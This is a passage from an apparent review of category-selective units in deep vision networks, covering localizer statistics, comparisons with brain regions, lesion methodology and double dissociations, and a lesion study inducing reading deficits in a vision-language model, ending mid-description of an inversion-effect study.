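For unit X, the index is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33. The variance is 0.5 in both groups, so d′ is 1/√0.5 = 1.41. Unit Y has the same averages and therefore the same index, but it responds to only one picture in each category, so its d′ is much lower. Unit Z separates faces from chairs as well as unit X does, but its index is low because it responds strongly to everything.

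If the four faces looked so alike that unit X responded at exactly 2 to each, its averages and its index would stay the same, but d′ would rise to 2.0. A high d′ for faces can therefore partly reflect similarity among the faces, which is one form of demand.

With n pictures in each category, the localizer's t-value is approximately d′ × √(n/2), so a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass as researchers add pictures. A threshold of t > 7 requires a d′ of about 0.58 with 288 pictures per category, but would require about 1.17 with 72.

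A statistically significant preference can be weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applied human localizers to a network that handles images and language, and found 339 units that preferred faces to every other category. The preference was consistent across these units (p < 0.001), but d′ was only 0.36. If the responses to faces and to other pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a unit with this d′ responds more strongly to a random face than to a random other picture only about 60% of the time.

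Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four criteria to the same network, which had learned to recognise faces and categorise objects. An index above 0.3 selected up to 20% of the units in a layer, while a d′ above 0.65 and two significance tests each selected at most 3%. When they treated each filter as one unit instead of counting every position separately, d′ selected the most, up to 35% of filters. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same criterion and definition of a unit. The filters that each criterion selected were about equally informative about who was in a picture, but no criterion's ranking of the filters closely matched the ranking from lesions.

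### What the localizer controls and what it leaves open

Dipani and Ratan Murty used pictures from fLoc, a set that Stigliani and colleagues published in 2015 for brain imaging. Its categories have similar low-level properties. Not all network studies have matched their categories this carefully. A public review of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived* raised the concern that the faces and objects came from different photo collections and differed in resolution, pose, background, contrast and brightness.

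Some sets of pictures also have similar amounts of variation within each category, but researchers usually measure this by comparing pixels. Two photographs can have very different pixels and still produce almost the same activations in a later layer. So even when pixel variation is equal across categories, the members of one category may be harder for the network to tell apart than the members of another.

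The localizer also can't control for the network's training, during which processing demand could have shaped a unit. Suppose a network was trained on 100,000 photographs of faces labelled with 1,000 names, and on 10,000 photographs of chairs with a single label. Its face units could come from what faces look like, from the finer labels or from the larger number of photographs, and the localizer would give the same result in each case.

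Knowing what a network was trained on can rule out some of these possibilities. Many of the networks in this section learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that ImageNet contains faces but has no class for them. If a network trained only to classify ImageNet develops face units, the reason can't be that it had to name individual people. Having to make fine distinctions might still have contributed indirectly, because ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, and a dog's face helps to identify its breed.

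### Training with language

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, tested whether learning from language changes the number of selective units. In the first version of the study, they compared two networks with the same basic convolutional design. ResNet-50 had learned to classify ImageNet images, while CLIP had learned to match pictures with written descriptions. They showed both networks 40 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. They counted a unit as selective if it responded significantly more to one category than to each of the others (p < 0.05). The table shows the percentage of selective units in the last convolutional layer.

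| | Faces | Bodies | Scenes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.20% | 1.80% | 0.81% | 1.34% |
| CLIP | 3.78% | 2.50% | 5.98% | 2.69% |

CLIP had more selective units than ResNet-50 for every category, but in many layers its units had a lower selectivity index, meaning that they distinguished their category from others less sharply.

This comparison couldn't isolate the effect of language, because CLIP had also learned from different pictures. Lu and Wang had also measured selectivity on the same pictures they used to choose the units. They changed both in the second version. They took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further on ImageNet to produce a numerical summary of each picture's caption as well as a class label. Another program had written the captions. They increased the number of pictures to 144 per category and used half to find the selective units and half to test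 them.

The extra training barely changed the network's ImageNet accuracy, which was 76.12% compared with 76.13% for the original. Lu and Wang again found that language training increased the number of selective units and weakened their selectivity, and CLIP showed the same pattern. The percentages of selective units in the two versions are not directly comparable, because a unit needs a d′ of about 0.45 to reach p < 0.05 with 40 pictures per category but only about 0.33 with 72.

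The second version keeps the network's design and the training pictures the same, but it doesn't hold processing demand constant. Summarising a caption can require distinctions that the class label doesn't, such as what else is in the picture. The language network was also trained more than the original. Giving another copy the same amount of extra training with captions from the wrong pictures would help to show how much of the change came from the captions' content.

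### Comparing selective units with the brain

Dipani and Ratan Murty found selective units in all their trained networks, then tested whether these units responded like the corresponding brain regions. They used 515 photographs that eight people had seen in a scanner. For each photograph, they averaged the responses of a network's face units and compared this average with the average response of each person's face area.

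After correction for measurement noise, the responses of different people's face areas to the photographs had a median correlation of 0.98. The network that best matched the brain overall fell short of the human level by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. The correction affects these numbers. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), a conference abstract, gives apparently uncorrected medians of 0.71 between people and 0.56 for networks across nine brain regions.

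Dipani and Ratan Murty also looked for specific differences between one network and one person's brain, then checked them in other networks, people and pictures. Face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and body units depended heavily on whether limbs were visible. The brain's place area responded much less to scenes with people in them, but the networks' scene units were less affected. Different localizers also identified very different sets of units, so Dipani and Ratan Murty recommend checking whether a conclusion holds with a second localizer.

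Janini and Cichy (2025) came to a more favourable conclusion about networks in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*. They tested one network and 16 people with pictures from 40 conditions, including animal faces, cartoon faces, round objects and empty rooms. The average responses of the network's face units to the 40 conditions correlated at 0.75 with those of the human face area. For scene units and the place area, the correlation was 0.92. But the face units didn't respond more strongly to cartoon faces than to objects, nor did the scene units respond more strongly to intact rooms than to rooms with rearranged surfaces. Changing the size of the picture also affected the network more than changing its category, whereas category had the larger effect in people.

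Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, extended the test to eight networks and 32 people. The average correlations were 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes. They fell to 0.59 and 0.83 without the preferred category, so the match didn't depend only on a general preference for faces or scenes.

For faces, the two groups' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Dipani and Ratan Murty's best network scores about 0.66 (the human level of 0.98 minus the gap of 0.32), which isn't far from Janini and Cichy's 0.73. The difference is larger for scenes, at about 0.70 for Dipani and Ratan Murty and 0.93 for Janini and Cichy. One likely reason is that Janini and Cichy averaged over more than 100 pictures in a typical condition. Averaging removes differences between individual pictures and leaves broad differences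 between kinds of picture, which are easier for a network to match.

Even a perfect match wouldn't explain why the units prefer faces, because the cause of that preference is still disputed for the face area itself. The training of Janini and Cichy's networks is more informative. The networks learned from unlabelled pictures, so no label required them to distinguish faces more finely than other objects, yet face units still made up 3.6% of the final layer tested. Face selectivity therefore doesn't require finer labels for faces, although some pictures may still have been harder for the networks to tell apart than others.

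### The features behind the preference

Whether a unit counts as a face unit can depend on which other categories the localizer includes. van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity for Faces*, studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after training it to recognise objects. Up to about 12% of the units in a layer preferred faces to everything else, including bodies, and up to about 2% preferred bodies. Another group of up to about 2% responded more to both faces and bodies than to other categories. A localizer without bodies would have counted these mixed units as face units. On new pictures, the units kept their preferences, but those preferences formed a continuum from faces to bodies instead of separate groups.

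Van Dyck and Dobs also trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the activations of each group of units. In the middle and later layers, it did better with face units and mixed units than with body units or unselective ones. The network's units therefore contained information about individual faces, even though it had learned only to recognise objects.

Simpler visual features account for part of the preference for faces. In all eight of Janini and Cichy's networks, the face units responded more to curved textures and objects than to ones with straight edges, even when curved chairs were compared with straight-edged chairs. The human face area did the same. Van Dyck and Dobs (2026) used ratings of object properties to predict how selective the responses to hundreds of categories were. A few properties, most of them about what the objects were, predicted selectivity well in the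 brain, while predicting it in networks took more properties, most of them visual.

Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci (2025), in *Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect of local features directly in a topographic network, whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. They showed it ordinary pictures and "texforms", which keep a picture's local texture but make the object unrecognisable. The table gives the selectivity index for each category.

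| | Brain region, ordinary pictures | Network units, ordinary pictures | Network units, texforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Hands | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Tools | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The body units kept about half their selectivity when the pictures contained no recognisable body, so texture must account for some of that selectivity. Cortinovis and colleagues had not yet tested the brain regions with texforms, so this result doesn't show that the network relies on texture more than people do.

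Another way to test the role of general features is to leave the preferred category out of training. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, did this with networks trained to predict brain responses, and most of the selectivity survived. Responses to other pictures were therefore enough for a network to learn which features drive a region, and those features produced a preference for the omitted category. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the regions respond to general visual patterns typical of the preferred category.

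### Face units in untrained networks

Baek and colleagues ran a localizer on untrained networks. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The categories had similar brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 out of 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to any other category (p < 0.001). If the responses had been unrelated to category, at most about 22 units would have passed by chance.

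These units' preference for faces must come from the pictures and the design of the network, not from processing demand, because the networks had not been trained to distinguish faces or do any other task. Each unit combines random patterns from the layers below it, and among tens of thousands of such combinations, a few will respond more to the layout of a face than to the other shapes.

Scrambled faces and texforms of faces produced no more activity in these units than other objects did, so the units weren't simply responding to facial features or skin texture. Baek and colleagues also found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including gazanias, a kind of flower. Classes tended to have more selective units when their pictures produced activations that were similar to one another and different from those of other classes (r = 0.59). Baek and colleagues suggest that faces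 have selective units because the layout of a face is simple and distinctive. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the search to object categories such as monitors, beds and chairs.

Other evidence shows that random networks can respond systematically to pictures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that 20 networks with different random weights shared some response patterns. These patterns came from regularities in natural images, which affect activations even when the filters are random.

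Later studies have questioned how robust the face units in untrained networks are. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports substantially fewer category-selective units in an untrained AlexNet than in trained networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks, and none met their criterion for faces, bodies and scenes. When they lowered the threshold from t > 7 to t > 3, they found some candidate units, but these units' preferences didn't consistently hold for new pictures. Janini and Cichy got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50.

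Different thresholds explain part of the disagreement. With 200 pictures per category, p < 0.001 requires a d′ of roughly 0.33, compared with about 0.58 for Dipani and Ratan Murty's main criterion. The choice of new pictures may also matter. Baek and colleagues tested their units on four new sets of faces, and the preference held for all of them. The later studies also used new pictures of the other categories, which is a harder test because a unit that prefers faces to flowers and horns may not prefer faces to scenes. Network design is a less likely explanation, since Dipani and Ratan Murty also tested AlexNet.

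An untrained copy is still a useful control for a trained network. If both have similar numbers of face units under the same localizer, training isn't needed to explain those numbers. If the trained network has more face units, or more selective ones, the difference comes from training, but the aspect of training responsible could be the pictures, the labels or the number of examples.

Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNet on ImageNet with one extra class of faces only. Its face units became more selective, although their number fell. All the faces had the same label, so the network didn't need to tell people apart for its face units to become more selective. But the added faces came from the study's own pictures, so some of the increase may be specific to those pictures.

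## Lesion tests and the problem of the harder task

Lesioning the units that a localizer finds tests whether a network's performance depends on them. If face recognition then gets much worse while object recognition barely changes, the units may be specialised for faces, or face recognition may be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, faced the problem of telling these explanations apart decades before anyone lesioned a vision network.

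### Face blindness and the mazes

Some people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can still recognise most other objects. Neuropsychologists once explained this by arguing that faces are harder to tell apart than most objects, so a patient who had lost part of a general visual ability might still recognise a cup or a comb but confuse similar faces.

Experiments on rats show that a single lesion can be misleading. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that rats could no longer run a complex maze they had learned if they lost more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A researcher who removed 30% of the cortex and tested both mazes would find that the rats could run only the simpler one. But the missing tissue wasn't specialised for complex mazes, because removing a different 30% would have had the same effect.

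Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the standard remedy to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who discussed Lashley's results in 1955. Teuber pointed out that if damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, sight might simply be more vulnerable to such damage. Better evidence would be a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impaired touch and spared sight. He called the two results together a double dissociation.

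For faces, the second result came from CK, a patient whom Moscovitch and colleagues described in 1997. CK had great difficulty recognising objects but recognised faces normally. If faces were only a harder kind of object, the damage that impaired his object recognition so badly should have impaired his face recognition at least as much.

Davies argues that the step from a double dissociation to separate functions is an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn, whereas Teuber called a double dissociation "conclusive proof". The inference also assumes, among other things, that the patients' brains were organised in the same way before the injuries and that the damage removed parts of the system without adding new ones. These assumptions are safer for networks, because a researcher can make both lesions in copies of the same trained network, and the network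 can't reorganise if the weights stay fixed afterwards.

### The resource artefact

Two opposite deficits can still come from one shared ability. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains this problem, called a resource artefact, citing a 1988 book by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Performance on two tasks may depend on the same resource but decline at different rates as that resource is lost. The table gives made-up scores for two patients who have lost different amounts of the resource. Both scored 100% on both tasks before their injuries.

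| | Resource left | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Patients 1 and 2 differ only in how much damage they have, but their results look like a double dissociation because patient 1 does better with objects and patient 2 does better with faces. This pattern arises because face recognition gets worse early and then levels off, while object recognition holds up for longer and then collapses.

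Comparing the patients with each other on each task exposes the artefact, because patient 1 is better than patient 2 at both. As long as having more of the resource never worsens performance, the patient with more of it will do at least as well on both tasks. One resource therefore can't explain two patients who each outperform the other on one task. CK and a person with pure face blindness are such a pair, because CK is better with faces and the other person is better with objects.

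### Double dissociation without separate modules

A double dissociation that passes this test rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that either lesion damaged a part devoted to one category. Plaut (1995) made this point in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, using a network that read words. The network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), a study of a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

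Bullinaria describes two patients whose reading the model could help to explain:

| | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient CAV | 55% | 36% |
| Patient PW | 13% | 67% |

One patient scored higher than the other on abstract words and lower on concrete words, so the scores are not an artefact of one type of word demanding more processing resources. By themselves, they don't show that the brain has a separate component for each type.

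Plaut's network had no such components. It learned to convert the spellings of 40 words into meaning features, and those features into pronunciations. Direct connections led from the spelling towards the meaning, and others led to "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on the correct meaning. Concrete words had more active meaning features than abstract words and relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Removing direct connections therefore impaired mainly abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units impaired mainly concrete ones.

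Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over this result is mostly about what to call a "module", but the mechanism matters for vision networks whatever the name. A network might have some units that capture fine detail and others that capture overall shape. If its face task is to name individuals and its object task is to name kinds of thing, it will need the detail units more for faces and the shape units more for objects. Lesioning each group in turn will then produce a double dissociation between faces and objects, even though the groups are specialised for levels of categorisation. *Commentary on Thomas* makes a related objection to the standard inference, which relies on performance with "two different experimenter-defined categories" of material. A researcher who compares only faces and objects will describe any division in the network in those terms.

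Very small networks can also produce double dissociations by accident. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater removed random units from networks of different sizes, the small ones sometimes lost one type of item and sometimes the other. In larger networks the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones. The reason is that one unit can dominate an answer in a small network. Bullinaria measures this with the ratio

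C = w_j a_j / Σ_k w_k a_k,

where a_j is the activation of one hidden unit, w_j is the weight from it to the output, and the sum covers all the inputs to that output. If C is far below 1, losing the unit changes little. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the total, because positive and negative inputs cancelled each other. With 100 hidden units, few were. He concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task.

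Modern networks are much larger, but a single unit can still matter a great deal. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), researchers removed each hidden unit of a word-repeating network in turn. Most lesions affected real and made-up words similarly, with slightly more errors on the made-up ones, so there was a single dissociation at most. Removing one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% for both, because the network stopped before finishing the word. Testing only made-up words could have made that unit look specialised.

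Selective reporting can also produce false double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network came from the tails of a bell curve. For example, a researcher might make 1,000 random lesions in such a network and, for each one, subtract the drop in object accuracy from the drop in face accuracy. If the differences follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 23 lesions will reduce face accuracy by at least 10 points more than object accuracy, and about 23 will do the reverse. Reporting one lesion from each tail would wrongly suggest that the network was specialised.

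### Why some tasks fail sooner in a network

Bullinaria's simulations also show what makes one task more vulnerable than another. He counted an output as correct if its summed input was beyond a threshold of 2.2, where the output reaches 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a large network, removing connections at random shrinks the summed input roughly in proportion to the number removed.

Suppose the correct output unit has a threshold of 2.2 and receives a summed input of 3 from a face and 6 from a chair. The undamaged network gets both right. With a proportion α of the connections left, the inputs are 3α and 6α. The face's input falls below the threshold when α is less than 2.2/3, or 0.73, so the network fails on the face after losing about 27% of its connections. It still recognises the chair until it has lost about 63%. Matching two tasks for accuracy before the lesion therefore doesn't guarantee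 that they are equally robust.

An item's distance from the threshold depends on training. Bullinaria found that networks learned regular or frequent items sooner and lost them later. When irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones, they withstood more damage. In a vision network, a category with many training images may likewise survive a lesion that impairs a category with few, even if no unit is specialised for either.

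Bullinaria found that how quickly performance fell on regular and irregular items depended on how he damaged the network. Comparing a lesion of whole units with a lesion of scattered connections would therefore be risky, because the two may affect the tasks differently. Bullinaria also reports that frequency and regularity together can produce a strong double dissociation in a network without separate modules.

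### A network trained on faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, looked for a double dissociation in a network that nobody had designed to have one. Networks trained only on objects did poorly at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly at recognising objects. Dobs and colleagues then trained a dual-task network on faces and objects together, using the same convolutional layers to name 1,714 people and 423 classes of object.

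To find out which filters each task relied on, they removed filters and measured how much the loss increased on faces and on objects. They ranked the filters by this effect, then removed the 20% that mattered most for faces and, in a separate test, the 20% that mattered most for objects. Each lesion mainly impaired recognition of the category it targeted. They concluded that the network had divided into separate systems for the two tasks.

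Their segregation index measures how far such a division goes. First, each drop in accuracy is expressed as a proportion of the accuracy before the lesion:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

For a lesion aimed at task A, with task B as the comparison,

index = (drop on A − drop on B) / (drop on A + drop on B).

The index is 1 if the lesion impairs performance only on task A and 0 if it impairs performance on both tasks equally. For a lesion aimed at task B, A and B are swapped in the formula, and the average of the two results describes the whole network.

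Dobs and colleagues also tested networks with other tasks in place of face recognition. The last column of the table shows what the ratio of the drop on the target task to the drop on the other task would be, assuming both lesions had the same index.

| Task trained alongside objects | Segregation index | Drop on target task relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.75 | 7 times |
| Food | 0.80 | 9 times |
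| Cars | 0.56 | 3.5 times |
| Control with randomly mixed tasks | 0.01 | about equal |

The control shows that ranking and removing filters doesn't produce a high index by itself. Food scored slightly higher than faces, so a network can separate tasks this way without faces being involved.

An example shows why the index needs both lesions. Suppose that a network has no specialisation and that any lesion of a given size has the same effect:

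| | Face accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any lesion | 80% | 90% |
| After the "face" lesion | 40% | 85% |
| After the "object" lesion | 40% | 85% |

The drop is 40/80 = 0.50 for faces and 5/90 = 0.056 for objects, so the face lesion scores (0.50 − 0.056)/(0.50 + 0.056) = 0.80, higher than the value Dobs and colleagues reported for their face network. The object lesion scores −0.80, because it also harms faces much more than objects, so the average is 0. Without the object lesion, the face lesion's score would look like strong evidence of a face system.

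The average is only reliable if the two lesions are about equally severe. For example, if patient 1 with the resource artefact represents the face lesion and patient 2 the object lesion, patient 1's drops are 0.40 for faces and 0.10 for objects, an index of 0.60. Patient 2's are 0.60 and 0.80, an index of 0.14. The average is 0.37, although both patients have damage to the same single resource. Removing 20% of the filters each time makes the lesions equal in size but not necessarily in severity. A study should therefore report all the accuracies as well as the index, so that readers can check whether each lesion impairs one task more than the other lesion does.

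The index also does not show how large the effects are. Drops of 0.5% and 0.05% give an index of 0.82, although both are small. If the comparison task improves after the lesion, its drop is negative, and the index can exceed 1.

Dobs and colleagues' result is good evidence against the idea that faces were simply the harder task, because the object lesion had the opposite effect, but it doesn't show whether the filters were specialised for faces or for fine distinctions. The network had to tell individual people apart but only had to sort objects into classes, so category and level of categorisation changed together. The control can't separate these explanations either, because when classes are randomly mixed, the two tasks have similar images and require similar distinctions, so both explanations predict an index near 0.

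The number of classes also differed, with 1,714 for faces and 423 for objects. More classes mean more chances that a wrong one will closely resemble the right one. The network also had far less training data for cars, which could make the car task more vulnerable to every lesion or leave it with fewer dedicated filters. The lower index for cars is therefore weak evidence that networks separate cars from other objects less than they separate faces from objects.

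### Lesioning the units that a localizer finds

Dobs and colleagues chose filters by their role in each task. Another method is to choose units with a localizer and then test whether they have the role that their responses suggest. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle did this in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. It was trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture while keeping the parts of its output as independent as possible. The researchers then trained a classifier to read the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the network's next-to-last layer. On average, the correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 61.5% of pictures.

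In one lesion test, researchers set all the network's face-selective units to zero and measured how much accuracy changed for each class, then did the same for body, scene and word units.

| Units removed | Examples of the classes most affected |
|---|---|
| Face units | Dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Body units | Animals, clothing |
| Scene units | Places, large objects |
| Word units | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

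The face lesion lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes it affected most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used one set of pictures to identify the classes and another to measure the damage, but the 53.2-point drop still describes the most affected classes, not a typical class.

Across all 1,000 classes, the patterns of damage from different lesions were largely unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 between lesions and a correlation of −0.21 between the face and scene lesions. If some classes had simply been more vulnerable than others, every lesion would have tended to harm the same ones, and these correlations would have been clearly positive.

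ImageNet divides dogs into many similar breeds, so units that carry fine detail could matter more for dogs than for most other classes. Seat belts and cradles are harder to explain this way, because neither class requires unusually fine distinctions. Their photographs often contain people, which supports the explanation that the units respond to something in faces, although the study did not vary the level of categorisation separately.

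Prince and colleagues also compared how strongly each class normally activated a group of units with how much accuracy that class lost when they removed the group. Classes that activated the units more strongly lost more accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.57. When they instead removed equal numbers of random units from the same layers, the correlation shrank almost to zero and the loss of accuracy varied little between classes. The relation stayed about as strong when they selected face units by a different criterion, or removed only the face units in one layer.

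Removing the face units from the first five stages of the network reduced the sixth stage's response to faces more than its response to other categories. The face units in different layers therefore seem to form a path through the network. But Prince and colleagues did not retrain the classifier after each lesion. Their results show which units the classifier had been relying on, but other units could still have carried information that a new classifier would have learned to use.

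In 2025, Lado and Dobs found less encouraging results for selectivity in the dual-task network that Dobs and colleagues had trained. They ranked the filters in its last convolutional layer by how selective they were for faces, and again by how much removing them impaired face recognition. Of the four selectivity measures they compared, the selectivity index came closest to the lesion ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.29. A negative correlation would indicate agreement if rank 1 went to the most important filter, but even then the agreement is weak.

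The two studies tested different things, so their findings on whether responses predict roles need not conflict. Prince and colleagues removed a whole group of units and measured which classes the network then recognised less well. Lado and Dobs ranked individual filters by their importance to a single task. A group's strong response can be a fair guide to what the group does even if its members differ in importance. Redundancy is one possible reason, because two filters that carry the same information will both rank low even if the network can't do the task without at least one of them.

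All four measures selected filters that were about equally informative about identity. This doesn't show which filters matter, because a classifier can find information that the network doesn't use.

### A reading deficit in a vision-language model

*Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) followed earlier lesion studies of language models and applied the same approach to reading. Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading despite normal intelligence and schooling. Many studies have found reduced activity in the brain's word area in people with dyslexia, but researchers disagree about whether this causes poor reading or results from it.

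The main model was Qwen2-VL-72B, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Honarmand and colleagues used a human localizer to find units that responded more to pictures of words than to scrambled words, faces and objects. They set the most selective units to zero, adding more until the model's accuracy on a reading test fell below 65%. They used this score, one standard deviation below the human average, as the threshold for dyslexia. The final lesion contained 6.89% of the units in the layers they had chosen.

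In the reading test, the model had to classify each string of letters as a real word or not. Honarmand and colleagues used 400 strings to decide how many units to remove and a separate 100 to measure the result. For comparison, they gave the model 12 visual puzzles, which required choosing the missing part of a pattern, and a comprehension test, which required matching a written sentence to one of two pictures. As another comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the undamaged model.

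| Units removed | Reading | Visual puzzles | Sentence comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-selective units | −32% | No significant drop | +10% |
| Random units in the same layers | −21% | −21% | −13% |

The random lesion harmed reading and visual puzzles equally, so reading doesn't seem more vulnerable than the puzzles to general damage in these layers. The two lesions also pass the test for a resource artefact. The model read better after the random lesion than after the word lesion, but did better on the puzzles after the word lesion, so the word lesion can't just have been a more severe version of the random one. Removing the units that mattered most for the puzzles would test this further, but Honarmand and colleagues did not report doing so.

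Reading declined steadily as the lesion grew, while performance on the puzzles fell only with larger lesions. This pattern alone would also fit a single resource that both tasks used but reading depended on more heavily. The comparison with the random lesion makes that explanation less likely.

With only 12 puzzles, one answer changes the score by about 8 percentage points, so a moderate impairment would be easy to miss. Some of the reading errors were blank or meaningless responses, which suggest a problem with producing an answer and not only with recognising a word. Unlike the two comparison tasks, the reading test also required fine distinctions between similar strings of letters.

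The choice of layers also affected the result. Honarmand and colleagues removed word-selective units from several parts of the model, including the part that processes the picture. They chose the one type of layer where the effect was specific to reading, so the final result looks cleaner than a typical lesion would. Lesions in the other parts harmed the puzzles more than reading. This shows that units can prefer words without being specialised for reading. Two more vision-language models also developed reading deficits without significant effects on the visual puzzles.

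The lesion is less convincing as a model of dyslexia. People with dyslexia have reduced activity in the word area, but reducing the activity of the model's word units had little effect on reading. Only complete removal reliably produced the selective deficit.

### Controls for a lesion study

Each of these studies used some of the controls that a sound lesion test needs, but none used all of them.

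| Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A second lesion aimed at the comparison task | One task may be more vulnerable to any damage |
| Many random lesions of the same size in the same layers | The deficit may come from the amount of damage or from chance |
| Lesions of several sizes | The chosen size may be the only one that gives a selective effect |
| Tasks matched for accuracy, number of answers and amount of training | One task may start closer to failure |
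| Separate images for choosing the units and testing the lesion | The units may matter only for the images used to find them |
| A check of the errors themselves | The network may have stopped producing usable answers |

Random lesions of equal size may be a weak comparison because targeted lesions usually do more damage. By testing several lesion sizes, researchers can compare targeted and random lesions that do equal damage. The next table gives made-up accuracies for a network that recognises faces and objects.

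| Filters removed | Face accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| 5%, random | 78% | 90% |
| 20%, random | 60% | 86% |
| 40%, random | 35% | 75% |
| 5%, chosen for their importance to faces | 60% | 87% |

The filters removed in the face lesion are important, but they are hardly more important to faces in particular than a larger random group. Compared with a random lesion of the same size, the face lesion looks highly specific, because it lowers accuracy by 18 more percentage points on faces and only 3 more on objects. But a random lesion of 20% of the filters has almost the same effect as the face lesion. It reduces face accuracy by the same amount and leaves object accuracy at 86%. The case for specialisation would be stronger if object accuracy had stayed at 90% after the face lesion.

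Matching the tasks for accuracy is harder when they have different numbers of possible answers. In a test with two answers, guessing gives 50%, so the 65% threshold in the dyslexia study is much closer to failure than it sounds. One way to correct for guessing is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which turns 65% into 30%. A score of 65% on the visual puzzles, which had five possible answers, would become 56%. Without this correction, the same loss of ability can look smaller in the test with fewer answers.

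Even after this correction, two tasks with equal accuracy may have different margins and so fail at different rates as damage increases. Researchers can measure this by making random lesions of increasing size. If accuracy for faces and objects falls along the same curve, a targeted lesion that impairs one more than the other can't be explained by one task being more fragile. If the curves differ, researchers can make the object task harder, for example by using more similar classes, and retrain the network until the curves match.

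## Training networks on category and level of categorisation separately

Researchers can't test the expertise hypothesis fairly in people, because almost everyone has far more practice with faces than with anything else. Even car experts start learning about faces before they start learning about cars. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham (2023), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, cite studies in which infants spent about a quarter of their waking time looking at faces.

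A researcher training a network can change the category, the number of pictures or the level of the labels while keeping the other two fixed.

### The cost of turning pictures upside down

The inversion effect is the loss of accuracy when pictures are upside down. Some animal experts show as large an effect for the animals they specialise in as for faces. According to Yovel and colleagues, both sides of the dispute took this as evidence that the same mechanism processes both, and the networks were a way to test that inference.

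The researchers trained VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of adjustable weights, to recognise 500 kinds of inanimate object. They then fine-tuned copies of it, training them further on new pictures and labels. The weights in every layer could change during fine-tuning.

| Network | Each label names | Pictures per class, 260 classes | Pictures per class, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
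| Objects | A kind of object | 300 | 100 |
| Bird species | A subtype of bird | 151 on average | 100 |
| Faces | An individual person | 300 | 100 |
| Individual birds | An individual bird | Not trained | 100 |

Only the 30-class networks had equal numbers of pictures, because there were too few photographs of birds. Yovel and colleagues also trained a face network and an object network from random weights, with 1,000 classes and 300 pictures per class. Both networks showed the same difference between faces and objects, so the difference didn't depend on starting from an object network.

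For the test, they used pairs of new photographs. Half the pairs showed members of the same class, such as two pictures of one person, and half showed members of different classes. For each pair they compared the activations in the network's next-to-last layer and calculated how similar they were. The score was

AUC = the probability that a random same-class pair is more similar than a random different-class pair.

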